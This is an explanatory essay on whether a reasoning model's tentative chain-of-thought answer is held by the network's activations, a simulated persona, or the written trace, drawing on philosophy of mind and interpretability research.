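# Whether the Network, the Simulated Persona or the Written Trace Holds a Reasoning Model's Tentative Answer

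## A trace that changes its answer, and three things that might have held the first one

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer, and the working sometimes contains an answer that the model later changes. Suppose a model is asked for the final price of an item that starts at 100, rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. It first writes that the two changes cancel, so the answer is 100. Then it writes "Wait" and corrects itself. The fall applies to 120, not 100, and 20% of 120 is 24, so the answer is 96. The model replies with 96, and a user who reads only the reply doesn't see that it first wrote 100.

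The trace, which many researchers call the chain of thought, is the text between the question and the final answer. A tentative answer is one that the model reaches partway through a trace and may still replace, like the 100 in the price example. That one lasts for about a sentence, but in longer traces a tentative answer can last for pages. If a tentative answer belongs to something in much the way a belief belongs to a believer, that thing is its holder. The three serious candidates are the network that does the computing, the character whose thinking the text portrays, and the text itself.

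### How the text comes about

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation arranged in layers. The calculation depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts using an enormous number of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, including while the model works on the price question.

The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the basic training task as next-token prediction, which means computing how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. One run of that calculation is called a forward pass. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer uses the weights to transform that list. The temporary numbers this produces are called activations. The weights are the same for every question, while the activations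 depend on the text and differ from token to token.

A forward pass ends in a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step, sampling, draws one of them at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token goes on the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A sequence of eleven tokens takes eleven passes through the same weights, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

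$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, $M$ is the network together with the random draw, and $\oplus$ means "add to the end".

In the price example, just after "so the answer is 100", the network gives some probability to tokens that would close the working and lead into the reply, and some to "Wait". The split might be 60% to 30%, with the rest spread over other words. Two runs that match exactly up to this point can then diverge because of a random number, one finishing with 100 and the other going on to 96. Once "Wait" is in the text, every later pass takes it as input, and in human writing a "Wait" is usually followed by a reason for it. In the trace, the reason (the fall applies to 120) comes after "Wait". Reading the trace won't show whether anything in the activations already counted against 100 by then.

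### Where "Wait" comes from

The network learned to stop and check its work through training, not from a rule written by a programmer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced the o1 model in 2024, credited reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs, with teaching the model to recognize and correct its mistakes. The Chinese company DeepSeek then published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). To train the model R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a network that had only learned to predict text, sampled 16 outputs for each question, and scored each one on whether the final answer was right and whether the working and the answer were inside the proper tags. It did not score the reasoning itself. Training then adjusted the weights to make outputs more probable if they scored above the average for their question.

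That was enough to raise R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. In a trace that DeepSeek printed, the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and goes back to the start.

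Under a reward like this, a price trace that asserts 100 and then corrects it to 96 earns as much as one that reaches 96 directly. Training rewards a correct final answer, whether or not anything believed the wrong one along the way.

The habit predates reinforcement learning, though. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the network DeepSeek had started from was already producing "Aha" and "wait" when tested on 500 mathematics questions. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) collects further findings that self-correction originates in pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from ordinary text. Reinforcement learning made it frequent. For R1, the model DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, training also began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, humanlike voice. The trace sounds like a person thinking aloud partly because people wrote the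 text the network learned from, and partly because developers wanted something readable. Its tone is therefore weak evidence that there is a thinker behind it.

The price example is less typical than one might guess. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences in which a trace arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop there, leaving out hedged guesses such as "maybe the answer is X". They used three open models of 32 billion weights each, on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Between 84% and 89% of traces contained only one proposed answer, which appeared about five to nine times on average. The other 11% to 16% contained two or more different answers, as the price trace does. "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or something similar immediately followed at least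 half of the proposals that were not the last in their trace. So "Wait" usually introduces a check that ends in the same answer.

### The three candidates

The network is the obvious candidate for what held the first answer, because it does all the computation, including any calculation of 20%. If some process treated the rise and the fall as cancelling, it ran in the network's activations, using weights fixed by training, and an answer presumably belongs to whatever worked it out. But the same weights serve many conversations at once, so "the network" needs a narrower meaning. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish the model as an abstract function, the hardware that runs it, and the "virtual instance", which is the model at work on one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. A plainer name for the last is the running instance. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*,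 likewise attributes "quasi-beliefs" (belief-like states that may or may not be real beliefs) to virtual entities tied to a conversation rather than to abstract models or hardware. The running instance also has some continuity, because later passes draw on the key-value cache, which stores activations from earlier tokens.

The trace reads as if somebody were thinking aloud, which suggests another candidate, the persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the network to an author. Predicting human text well takes some grasp of what the people in it believe and want, so pretraining produces a network that can write many characters, and later training settles on one of them, the Assistant. A persona is a character with fairly stable beliefs and traits. In one of the paper's examples, a woman named Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job,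 unaware that he wants it himself. Readers can talk about what Linda believes without supposing that the network believes it too. The price trace can be read the same way, as a character overlooking something, saying 100, and then catching the mistake. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether this reading extends to traces, since the network might treat its trace either as the Assistant's thinking or as a calculation that helps it write the Assistant's lines. There is also an older worry that playing a role does not create a second holder of beliefs.

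The argument that the trace holds the tentative answer is that little else lasts from one pass to the next. Levy and colleagues imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets completely, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. If "so the answer is 100" is on the board when an interval begins, the person won't remember it but can still read it. They argue that the network is in much the same position, because each pass gets only the text so far and what it could rebuild from that text, in which they include the key-value cache. Philosophers have similarly argued that a notebook can serve as a memory.

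*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) took traces that contained the right answer to a question about a set of documents, replaced that answer with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, and let the model continue with all the documents still in view. Across four sizes of the Qwen3 model, it gave the planted title in 27.5% to 41.8% of the edited cases. A wrong answer in the trace can therefore steer the model's answer. But in most cases the model did not repeat the planted title, and when it did, a network still had to read the words for them to have any effect.

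### What depends on the choice

100 may never have been anyone's answer. The price trace also contains 120 and 24, and nobody would ask who believed the answer was 24. Levy and colleagues describe a program that computes the Catalan numbers (a sequence from counting problems) by writing down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 on the way to 42. The program needs the 14 to compute 42, but it would be odd to call 14 its opinion. Unlike the 14, the sentence "so the answer is 100" has the form of an assertion, but that form does not guarantee that anybody believes it.

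The philosopher Jonathan Birch would doubt that anybody holds the answer, or at least anybody who lasts. As Keeling and Street (2026) present his view in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, users project a lasting character onto a string of separate processing events, which may take place in different data centres and are connected only by a textual record. He allows that a single forward pass might in principle have a momentary mental state. In the price example, 100 could then have been an answer for the length of one pass, held by something that was gone by the time "Wait" was generated. Keeling and Street disagree with him. They think it plausible that characters really do have beliefs and last through a conversation, because attributing beliefs to them predicts how the conversation will go far more efficiently than describing the machinery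 does. If they are right, 100 could have been a character's answer in the full sense. However, their argument concerns characters that emerge between a user and a model, and a trace has no second party in it.

The choice of holder also affects whether "Wait" marks a change of mind, since the same holder has to have 100 and then give it up for 96. Some philosophers require more. On the demanding accounts of reasoning that Millière and Buckner describe, a subject revises her attitudes in the light of reasons and must take those reasons to support the conclusion, so something would have to drop 100 *because* the fall applies to 120. Other accounts require only the right kind of rule-governed step between internal representations, with no subject who appreciates anything. A board with 100 on one line and 96 on the next has changed, but to say that it changed its mind, one would probably have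 to count the board and its reader as a single thinker.

The word "Wait" in a trace is not a reliable sign of insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million traces for shifts from one strategy to another. They found such shifts in about 6% of traces, which were typically less accurate than the rest. Their models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest current systems. A change of strategy is also a stricter criterion than a corrected slip like the one about the price.

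An experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that activations associated with a model's stated confidence influence whether it writes "Wait". After each answer in a trace, they had the model complete a sentence rating its confidence from 0 to 9, and they computed the average difference in activations between high and low ratings. They then added or subtracted that difference at the answers while the network was choosing its next token. Subtracting it raised the probability of a word like "Wait" by 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the model, and adding it lowered the probability by 0.22 to 0.34. This doesn't show that anything changed its mind, since the network could be representing a character's low confidence in the answer.

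The last question is whose error was corrected. Marks and colleagues discuss a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong. The author may also have been unable to write the character any better, perhaps from believing the same thing, or may be using the line for another purpose, such as carrying a coded message. The price example allows the same three possibilities. The network may have been able to produce 96 but written a believable slip for its character, in which case only the character erred. It may have had nothing better than 100 at that point, in which case the network erred and later did better. Or the sentence about 100 may have worked as an intermediate mark whose use to the network has little to do with its English meaning, a possibility Levy and colleagues take seriously even for phrases like "I need to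 reconsider this approach". In that case, it is unclear whether there was an error at all. The printed trace would be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart takes measurements inside the network, or experiments that change the text and track what follows.

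## What it takes to hold an answer

Measurements and experiments can't show whether the network, the persona or the trace holds an answer without some standard for what holding one involves. A researcher might decode 100 from the network's activations, or cut the trace short and get 100 as the reply. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether either result would reveal a belief, and their standards support different candidates.

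### Storing, stating and being ready to say

A textbook that works through the price problem contains the answer 96, but the book doesn't believe that the price is 96. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, make the point with animal tracks in snow. A person can learn from the tracks which animals came by, although the snow itself knows nothing. Something stores an answer if someone else can recover the answer from its state, whether or not it believes the answer. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) build *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* on this contrast. They first defend the library view, on which even new sentences may inherit their meaning from the human writing behind them, and then argue that the view has trouble with models that refer to new things.

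Stating an answer isn't enough to hold it, either. An actor can say "the answer is 100" on stage without having any view about the price. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French pronouncing French sentences by their sound. The speaker has many beliefs, but the sentences don't reveal them.

Being likely to give an answer is also not enough to hold it. Before anyone touches a pocket calculator, it is already true that the right keystrokes will make it show 96, but the calculator doesn't yet hold that answer. The network may similarly have been likely to write 100 as soon as the question arrived, before any working. Some philosophers define belief as a disposition, but they mean a disposition to behave as if something were true, and producing "100" on request is only a small part of that. Believing that the price is 100 would also include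 being disposed to count out 100 at the till and to deny that the item is cheaper now.

### Interpretationism

For an interpretationist, a system has a belief if attributing the belief best explains what the system does. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are prominent defenders of this view. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. The system's behaviour has to be complex enough to need this kind of explanation, but the system doesn't need any particular internal workings. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, so on their view a system without goals has no beliefs.

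A persona meets this standard well, but the bare text of a trace does not, because it has no behaviour to explain until a network reads it. Keeling and Street apply this standard when they argue that attributing beliefs to characters is an efficient way to predict a conversation.

If the model wants to give the right price and believes it is 100, it should finish and reply 100. But with a 60–30 split between closing the working and writing "Wait", it finishes only twice as often as it starts a check. The description "It thinks the answer is 100 but may check" covers both continuations and fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that "Wait" usually introduces a check ending in the same answer.

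Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to language models. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a lot, which makes it hard to see one set of goals behind it. They suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. That helps with differences between conversations, but the answer in the price trace changes within a single conversation. Dividing that conversation into two agents, one that believes the answer is 100 and one that believes it is 96, would preserve both beliefs, but then neither agent would have changed its mind.

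Chalmers defines quasi-beliefs by the interpretationist test, and they may or may not be real beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that the price is 100 if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes it. The scheme has to be appropriate because the same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and desires. A system that writes 100 might believe the price is 100 and want to be right, or believe it is 96 and want to be wrong. To the objection that a system's behaviour is too unstable to interpret this way, Chalmers replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough.

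### Representationalism and its four criteria

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that to believe the price is 100, a system needs an internal state that represents the price as 100 and has the right effects on the rest of its processing. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the first requirement with a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to read the position from the model's activations. The probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, although nobody had shown the model a board. This shows that the activations carry information about the position. Snow carries information too, so whether the internal state has the right effects on processing needs separate evidence.

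*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy. The state should be right on most questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model succeeds. A mistaken 100 can still meet this requirement, since a kind of state that usually marks true answers can sometimes mark a false one. Accuracy is hard to test because other properties coincide with truth in any convenient set of test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

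Coherence requires that the state be consistent with the model's other states and stay the same when the claim is reworded. If an item's price started at 100 and the state marks 100 as the final price, it should also mark "the price ended where it started" as true and "the item got cheaper" as false. Coherence alone is too weak a test, since a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass it nearly as well as one that tracked truth.

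Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state should work across subjects. A probe that finds the model's current answer in percentage problems should also find it in chemistry problems. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly for researchers' convenience, and they cite some weak evidence that models fail it. In one study, the direction in the activations that separated true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

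The snow fails the criterion of use, which requires the model to draw on the state, as a person draws on a belief, when it computes what to write. Researchers can test this by altering the state. In Herrmann and Levinstein's toy example, they push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was using that representation.

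They leave open how beliefs should change over time. The usual Bayesian rule is

$$P_1(H) = P_0(H \mid E)$$

where $P_0(H)$ is the old degree of belief in a hypothesis $H$, and $P_1(H)$ is the new one after learning the evidence $E$. The price trace fits this rule badly. Nothing arrives from outside between 100 and 96, and an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have done the arithmetic at the start. Only a limited reasoner can have a tentative answer of this kind, so the standard for revising one has to allow for changes that come from further thinking.

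If holding an answer takes an internal state that represents it, as representationalists think, then the running instance of the network is the strongest candidate, because its activations are the obvious internal states. The persona has no internal states apart from the network's. The written trace counts as internal only if the network and its text form one system.

### Truth as the standard

Hofweber and colleagues add that a state that represents the world and guides behaviour is a belief only if falsehood alone would make it defective. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, but someone who only imagines it is not.

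A network that has only learned to predict text seems to have no states of this kind. Training shapes its internal states to give the right probabilities for the next token, so even a false internal model of the world would serve its function if it helped with prediction. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a network has no beliefs. Further training can change this by rewarding truthful replies, which makes truth part of the internal states' function. They concede that the details are unclear, since human raters reward what they believe to be true.

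Reasoning models trained like DeepSeek's are rewarded for truth only in the final answer, so the state behind a tentative 100 may have the function of helping the trace reach a correct answer, which a false step can sometimes do. The argument against prediction-only networks therefore also applies to these models, but with less force. The model could stop at 100 and submit it, and most traces propose only one answer, so whatever produces the words "so the answer is" has usually been trained toward being right.

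Norms of truth come with norms of coherence, such as the rule against believing something and its negation at the same time. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish breaking these norms from falling outside them. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational. After the correction, the price trace still contains both "so the answer is 100" and the later conclusion that it is 96. The page breaks no norm by containing both, but a believer who accepted 96 while still believing 100 would be irrational. By this standard, the text alone is ruled out as arational, and the running instance and the persona are still candidates.

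### What "tentative" adds

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it. A system can believe a proposition, want it to be true, or merely suppose it to work out what follows. A mechanic's suspicion that the battery is faulty leads her to test it first, even if she doesn't believe it is. If the battery is fine, she wasn't wrong in the way she would have been if she had believed it was faulty.

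"Suppose the answer is 100" would express an attitude like hers. "So the answer is 100" reads more like what Chalmers calls a judgement, or active belief, which would be in a network's activations. He contrasts judgements with standing beliefs, which would be in the weights. The price of this item is too specific to be a standing belief. If the weights supplied anything, it was probably the general mistake of assuming that equal percentage rises and falls cancel out.

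An answer can also be tentative because there is little confidence behind it. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's confidence in a proposition $p$ by asking it whether $p$ is the case:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of replies that assent ("yes", "indeed"), and $ds(p)$ is the total for replies that dissent. Evasive replies are not counted. If assent to "the final price is 100" had a probability of 0.6 and dissent 0.2, the confidence would be 0.75. Higher confidence is supposed to make a belief harder to give up. The mechanic example shows that reliance is separate from confidence, because a hunch with a confidence of 0.3 can still determine everything she does next.

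### The sceptics

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns against saying that the network on its own, which he calls the bare-bones model, "believes" anything. Such a network may register that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that is no more knowledge of geography than expecting "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle" is knowledge about twinkling. Belief in the full sense requires a capacity to tell truth from falsehood, and the bare network can't check its words against the world or against other speakers. Shanahan does think it makes sense to ask whether a complete system has beliefs, though he denies them to a simple question-answering program. He also accepts "believes" as shorthand, as when someone says that a phone thinks it is in the car park.

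In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to stop calling a trace's intermediate tokens thoughts. A person's "aha" can mark a sudden change in an internal state. They argue that a model has no such state, and that its next forward pass differs from the last only by one extra token in the text. They also collect evidence that a trace can improve a model's answers without leading to them logically. Their claim is narrower than their tone suggests, because it concerns whether users can interpret traces, and they exempt research on how the tokens help the model.

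Herrmann and Levinstein object that Shanahan infers how a system works from what it is for. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains. A network trained to predict text might do so too, because knowing physics helps to predict a physics textbook. This is a good answer to the claim that a predictor can't represent truth. It doesn't answer the argument about standards of correctness, which is that the network's representation isn't a belief, even if it has one. Shanahan's demand for an outside check has also become easier to meet since 2022. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents that run tests and change course when a plan fails.

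In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) take a more relaxed view, borrowed from Dennett. He wrote that one might as well call a raccoon's informational state a belief, since using a technical name instead wouldn't change the predictions. They add that strict definitions of belief exclude many beliefs that people have. Their own models, with about 100 million weights, had only slightly belief-like qualities and answered paraphrased questions consistently less than 70% of the time.

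The "aha" argument proves less than it seems to. An "aha" adds only one token to the text, but the activations at that token depend on everything before it and can differ greatly from those at the previous token. Cheng and colleagues changed how often "Wait" followed an answer by altering activations associated with confidence, so there is some internal state that such a word could reflect. The argument is stronger if Kambhampati and colleagues mean that no state carries over independently of the text.

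Most of the question remains even if the sceptics are right that nothing in the system believes anything. In that case, nobody was wrong about the price or changed their mind, but something still represented 100 as the answer for some time, and later steps either depended on it or didn't. Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes" for such cases. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal without having a mind. One can still ask whether a representation of 100 was the network's estimate of the price or its estimate of what a character would say.

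### Five questions about "100"

The standards overlap enough to give a checklist for each candidate:

1. Content: does it have a state that means "the final price is 100"?
2. Use in later steps: does that state affect what comes next?
3. Persistence: does the state last, and for how long?
4. Sensitivity to evidence: would reasons against 100 weaken or remove it?
5. Ownership: is 100 the candidate's own answer, or one that it stores, recites or attributes to someone else?

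Content is hard to establish in the activations because 100 is also the starting price, so a probe that finds "100" there may have found the number in the question rather than the tentative answer. The sentence in the trace is unambiguous to an English reader, which gives the text, and any character speaking through it, an initial advantage on this criterion.

The same coincidence makes it unclear whether anything uses the tentative answer of 100. The correction is calculated from 120, which comes from the starting price and not from the mistaken answer. The only visible role of the 100 is as the answer that "Wait" interrupts. To find out whether it has any other effect, somebody would have to change it and rerun the rest of the reasoning.

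The candidates differ in how long they hold the answer. The words stay in the written trace until the end. The running instance keeps a record in its key-value cache of having proposed 100, but recording a proposal isn't the same as still accepting it. The character gives up the answer after about a sentence.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to strong counter-evidence, and frozen weights can't change. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that activations do change within a conversation, so active beliefs could pass her test even if standing ones fail. In the price trace, 100 is replaced for a good reason, but that reason appears only after a random draw has selected "Wait". It would take many runs from the same point to show whether the mistake itself made a correction likely.

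The running instance can be said to hold the answer 100 only if the network's activations favoured 100 over 96 while it was writing that answer. The character may hold the answer either way.

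## The network as holder: weights, activations and the running instance

The network computes a probability for 100 before 100 appears in the trace. When it processes "is", the last word of "so the answer is", it produces probabilities for the next token, perhaps 70% for "100" and 10% for "96". A random draw then picks "100". If anything in the network favoured 100 over 96 when the answer was written, it was in the activations at "is". The network held 100 for longer than one pass only if those activations can affect later passes.

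### How activations reach later tokens

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with two parts each. An attention layer adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector, or list of numbers. A multi-layer perceptron then processes that vector alone and adds its output to it. The vector becomes a running total of what the blocks have computed for that token, which researchers call the residual stream. Many of them think that particular directions in it, called features, represent particular things.

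Beckmann and Butlin use the phrase "Michael Jordan plays" as an example. One attention layer moves the *Michael* feature to "Jordan". The perceptrons combine the two names and retrieve a *plays basketball* feature from the weights. Another attention layer moves that feature to the last word, where it makes "basketball" a likely continuation.

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. For every token, a head computes a value, which holds information that later tokens can use, and a key, which works like an index entry for that information. For the current token it also computes a query, and it compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current token's residual stream:

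$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $q$ is the current query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ is the length of the key and query vectors. The product $q \cdot k_i$ is large when the query and the key point the same way, and the shares $a_i$ add to 1. Suppose that, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, a head working on "Wait" has scores of 3 for "100", 1 for "cancel" and 0 for "the". If these were the only tokens, the head would take about 84% of its output from "100", 11% from "cancel" and 4% from "the".

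The network stores the keys and values in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. Beckmann and Butlin count the links this creates in Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. At token 101, it has 8 heads in each of 80 layers, and each head can draw on 100 earlier positions, which makes

$$8 \times 80 \times 100 = 64{,}000$$

links. Each carries 128 numbers, or about 8 million numbers altogether. That is how much the network has available, and it may use far less, since many of the shares can be close to zero.

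Attention also works within a layer. A head in layer 60 reads only the keys and values that earlier tokens produced for layer 60. Anything the network first computes in layer 60 can therefore affect later passes only from layer 61 upwards, unless the network outputs it as a token. Once "100" is in the text, it enters the next pass at the first layer, and all 80 layers can process it.

### The cache after the correction

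A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. When the network generates "Wait" and then the reason, it adds new keys and values to the cache without changing the entries for "is" and "100". A running instance can therefore correct its answer only by adding to the cache. The cache is like a paper ledger in which a correction goes on a new line and the reader has to know that the later line counts.

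By the end of the trace, the cache contains activations from a pass that favoured 100 and from passes that favoured 96, so its contents alone can't be the network's current answer. That answer would have to be something the latest pass computes from them, such as how probable 100 and 96 would be if the model had to reply at once.

Some recent models store less. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes the Qwen3.5 models as hybrids in which three of every four layers keep a fixed-size state instead of an entry for each token. Each new token updates that state, so information from "100" can fade as the trace goes on. The remaining quarter still keep an entry for every token.

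### "Rabbit" before the line

The best-known example of an answer-like state that comes before the words is from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic says its researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature and added one for a different word, the line ended differently, but only if they made the change at the line break.

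Through attention, the network can use the state at the line break as it writes the second line. Beckmann and Butlin argue that this state does much of what an intention does. It forms before the action, guides the choice of words along the way, and brings about the outcome it represents.

Not all models work this way. *Where's the Plan?* reports that in three families of open models, a probe could find the coming rhyme in the activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But only Gemma-3-27B depended on those activations to produce the rhyme. In the others, the activations at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme, and the models kept drawing on the rhyme word in the first line.

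*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning, under which a representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard in simple cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" caused them to write "an" rather than "a". When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

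A state like this could occur during the price trace, with "100" active before the words "so the answer is". *What's the plan?* makes that more plausible because it found, across many models, that changing activations could alter the coming answer to a question as well as a coming rhyme. Still, "rabbit" stands for a word the model is going to write, and a state that stands for "100" in the same way might be a plan to write "100" without being a view about the price.

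### Which network could hold the answer

The weights can't hold 100 as a temporary answer. Something that has an answer and then gives it up must change, and the weights are the same numbers before and after "Wait". They may also be producing thousands of other traces at that moment, including one on the same question that has already reached 96. If the weights hold 100 relative to the shorter text and 96 relative to the longer one, then the holder is the weights processing a particular text, which is the running instance.

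Chalmers considers four candidates for what a user talks to, and each is also a candidate for what holds a tentative answer. One is the abstract model, which he rejects, according to Beckmann and Butlin, because an abstract function need not run anywhere, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently across contexts that no single description of its character fits.

The next candidate is a hardware instance, which changes as it works, unlike an abstract function. However, one conversation may use many processors in several data centres, and one processor may handle many conversations at once. If the hardware handling the price trace were the holder, it might hold 100 as its answer to the price question along with answers to several other users' questions.

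The third candidate is the virtual instance, or running instance, which resembles an online shopping cart. It remains the same cart while a shopper fills it, even if several servers take turns storing its contents. The fourth candidate, which Chalmers prefers, is a thread. Congdon (2025) quotes the definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A thread is a series of instances in which each new instance receives the previous one's conversation history as its context. Chalmers describes the link as roughly a memory relation.

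The candidates differ over what continues when a trace moves:

| Candidate | Same server throughout | Same model on another server | Different model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Continues | Continues | New one begins |
| Hardware instance | Continues | New one begins | New one begins |
| Virtual instance | Continues | Continues | New one begins |
| Thread | Continues | Continues | Continues |

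Chalmers divides a thread into periods in which an instance handles a single conversational step. If a step is one reply, the whole price trace, including both 100 and 96, falls inside one period. So for an ordinary trace, it makes no difference whether the holder is a virtual instance or a thread.

### Birch's objection and the attention links

Birch's doubt that anybody lasts through a conversation applies to all four candidates. He has in mind theories on which a person lasts through time because earlier mental states cause later ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit used "connectedness" for the direct links, such as remembering something, keeping a belief or carrying out an intention, and "continuity" for overlapping chains of them. Birch compares a chatbot to a medical practice where a patient sees a different doctor each time. The new doctor can read the previous doctor's notes but is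 still a different person.

Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of the same model are much more alike than two doctors. If the second doctor had exactly the same memories and dispositions as the first, the two would plausibly be psychologically continuous, even without notes. They concede that this reply doesn't help when a service sends some questions to a larger or smaller model.

Keeling and Street also distinguish two readings of Birch. On the weaker one, a single copy of the model could support a continuing character, and continuity fails only when another copy takes over. On the stronger one, continuity already fails between one forward pass and the next. They favour the weaker reading because Birch puts so much emphasis on distant data centres. If they are right, his objection hardly applies to the price trace, which one copy would normally write from start to finish.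 Only the stronger reading would separate the pass that favoured 100 from the one that produced "Wait".

Beckmann and Butlin argue that the stronger version, Birch's claim that the only continuity in a conversation is the textual record, leaves out the attention links. These links are numerous, and some of what they carry, such as "rabbit", resembles a belief or an intention.

Birch also points out that many models are mixtures of experts, which send different queries to different subnetworks. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the choice of experts, made separately for each token, affects only the perceptron part of a block. The attention layers are the same for every token, and all the experts read from and add to the same residual stream.

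They also ran a small experiment on the cache of the open model Qwen 3 32B, using a long conversation in which the assistant had gradually come to describe itself as a conscious being. They left the text unchanged but moved the stored keys and values for the assistant's earlier words, in 16 of the model's layers, by about 15% towards the ordinary assistant's. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original cache and a "language model" all ten times with the edited one. Across 12 further questions, the edit lowered the average score for claiming to be that conscious being from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

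The words were identical in both conditions, so the stored activations must have affected the replies. This is good evidence that later passes use more than the words. But it comes from one preliminary test on one model, and the edit put contents in the cache that this text would not normally produce. The test also concerned how the model described itself rather than an answer partway through a problem. It does not show that the cached state at "is" affected the correction to 96.

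Birch also argues that the activations at one step don't determine the activations at the next, because a random draw comes in between. In the price trace, the state at "100" could lead to either a finished reply or a "Wait". But chance doesn't remove the connection between the steps. If someone writes two plans on slips of paper and draws one, the plan they carry out is still theirs. The network's activations set the probabilities for the draw, and the cache keeps those activations available afterward.

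A tentative answer also needs less continuity than a person does. Birch asks whether anyone is there throughout a conversation. For the running instance to have held 100, a state favouring that answer only has to last for the few tokens between "is" and "Wait", in a form that later passes can use. The links make that possible even if nothing in the system amounts to a lasting person.

### Recomputation on another server

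A service doesn't always keep the cache when a conversation moves to another server. It could send the cache along, but that takes a lot of storage and bandwidth. Beckmann and Butlin say the standard practice is to rebuild the cache by running the network over the existing text, which engineers call prefill. Prefill is faster than writing the text was, because the network already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel.

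Suppose the price trace moves to a new server just after "so the answer is 100". The new server processes the whole text, and at "is" it again computes a probability of about 70% for "100". It doesn't sample a token there, because the next one is already in the text. At the end of the text, it computes nearly the same probabilities for finishing and for "Wait" as the old server would have. Rounding can cause small differences, but Beckmann and Butlin think they are too small to change what a feature like "rabbit" represents.

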